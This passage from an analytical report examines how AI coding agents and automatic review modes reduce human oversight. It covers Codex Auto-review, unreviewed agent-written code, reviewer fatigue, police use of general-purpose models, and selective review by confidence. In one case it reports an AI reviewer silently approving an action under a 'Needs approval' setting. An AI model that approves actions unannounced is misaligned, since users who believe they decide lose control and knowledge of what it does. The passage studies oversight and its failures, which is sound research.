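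OpenAI's Codex has a similar option, Auto-review mode, which sends approval requests to a second AI agent instead of the user. OpenAI reported that sessions in this mode stop for human approval about 200 times less often than under manual approval. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* states that "higher-risk actions should stop for review", but in Auto-review mode software does much of that reviewing. OpenAI had to test the mode's safety with partly artificial cases because its own staff's work contained too few of the dangerous situations it was worried about.

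Users may not know when software has taken over the review. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. When Claude was set to "Needs approval", an AI reviewer sometimes approved actions without telling the user. In one case, it allowed Claude to create an email draft. The draft was harmless, but the setting suggested that a person would decide.

Finished code can also go without review. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* found no human reviewer on record for 44.3 percent of 230 agent-written changes that projects on the code-sharing site GitHub had accepted in May and June 2026. This is an upper limit on the share that nobody checked, because the person who ran the agent may have read the code first. The figure also doesn't show whether the same projects had previously reviewed such changes.

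The switch to automatic checks is therefore the clearest observed case of removing human oversight. Where the new modes are on, software makes decisions that users used to make. The switch was made partly because review took users' time and interrupted their work, not because of reviewers' wages. Judging by Anthropic's test, much of the review that the automatic checks replaced was already nominal.

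### The dispute over keeping a person in the loop

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that today's agents weaken the oversight they depend on. An agent produces plans, commands and messages faster than a person can follow. The user gets tired of approving requests and starts to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. The user also gets less practice at the work and becomes worse at judging it. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in factories and other automated settings, where operators become less prepared to take over when a machine fails as the machine does more of the work.

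The evidence that people become less vigilant is stronger than the evidence that they lose skill. Anthropic's testers became less vigilant within a single session, and Dissanayake and colleagues' participants trusted code that had passed its checks. Neither study followed people long enough to show whether they lost skill. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said that "my coding skills are getting rusty", but in the experiment, people who said they had more experience with agents did no better or worse at fixing hidden faults.

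Skill did matter, however. Beginners in Python, the study's programming language, fixed 17 percent of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. Oversight will get worse if years of delegating to agents leave fewer people with advanced skills, but this is still a prediction, as is Mitchell and colleagues' warning that developers may train future systems on users' careless approvals.

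Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add pauses at important moments and help users understand what the agent is doing. They want employers to rotate reviewers, train them to notice fatigue and keep their skills in use. All these measures would make review more expensive, so an organisation that adopted agents to save labour would have a reason to resist them.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) makes a more fundamental objection, based on policing. A tool built for one task, such as matching faces, has a measurable error rate, and it is fairly clear where its work ends and an officer's judgement begins. A general-purpose model may summarise a witness statement or assess a report about a vulnerable child. Two good summaries can use different words, and a bad one can mislead without containing a false sentence. Relins and Birks conclude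 that human oversight, as police guidance describes it, depends on conditions that these models remove. They recommend that police stop using general-purpose AI in operations until there is adequate evidence that it is safe.

If their argument is right, a police force may have to choose between productivity and real oversight. An officer can find out that an important detail is missing from a summary only by reading the original statement, which uses up much of the time the summary saved. This conclusion comes from reasoning about the work, not from measuring what police forces have done.

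Reviewers may not need to check every case. READY shows that they can use a system's stated confidence to find the cases where it is more likely to be wrong, and sampling and value limits can reduce the work further. The argument for selective review is strongest where each case has a correct answer, as in a medical audit or most insurance claims. READY could choose its confidence thresholds only because it had the correct answers for 375 cases. Setting a threshold for summaries of witness statements would be much harder, because people would first have to agree on which summaries were good enough.

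Better tools might also make each review more effective. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave people 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the system's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades, and they wanted an interface that would help them do so. These preferences don't show that such an interface would help people find more errors. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies of tools and procedures for monitoring and auditing AI, and found that relatively few tested them in realistic working conditions.

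The last reply is that more accurate systems will make most review unnecessary. Review does become less valuable as errors become rarer, and people may also get worse at spotting the errors that remain. During Anthropic's test, users' catch rate fell from 17 to 5 percent. If the same drop occurred while dangerous commands became ten times rarer, the average benefit of a review would fall by a factor of 34. Supporters of automatic checking can treat this as a reason to stop asking users, while Mitchell and colleagues would treat it as a reason to redesign the user's job.

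Across READY's 16 systems, accuracy had almost no correlation with how well a system identified its own mistakes. GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 were equally accurate on their own, but to meet the target, people would have had to review 32 percent of GLM-5.2's cases, compared with 21.3 percent of GPT-5.5's. An organisation that switches systems therefore has to remeasure how much review it needs, even if the new system makes fewer errors.
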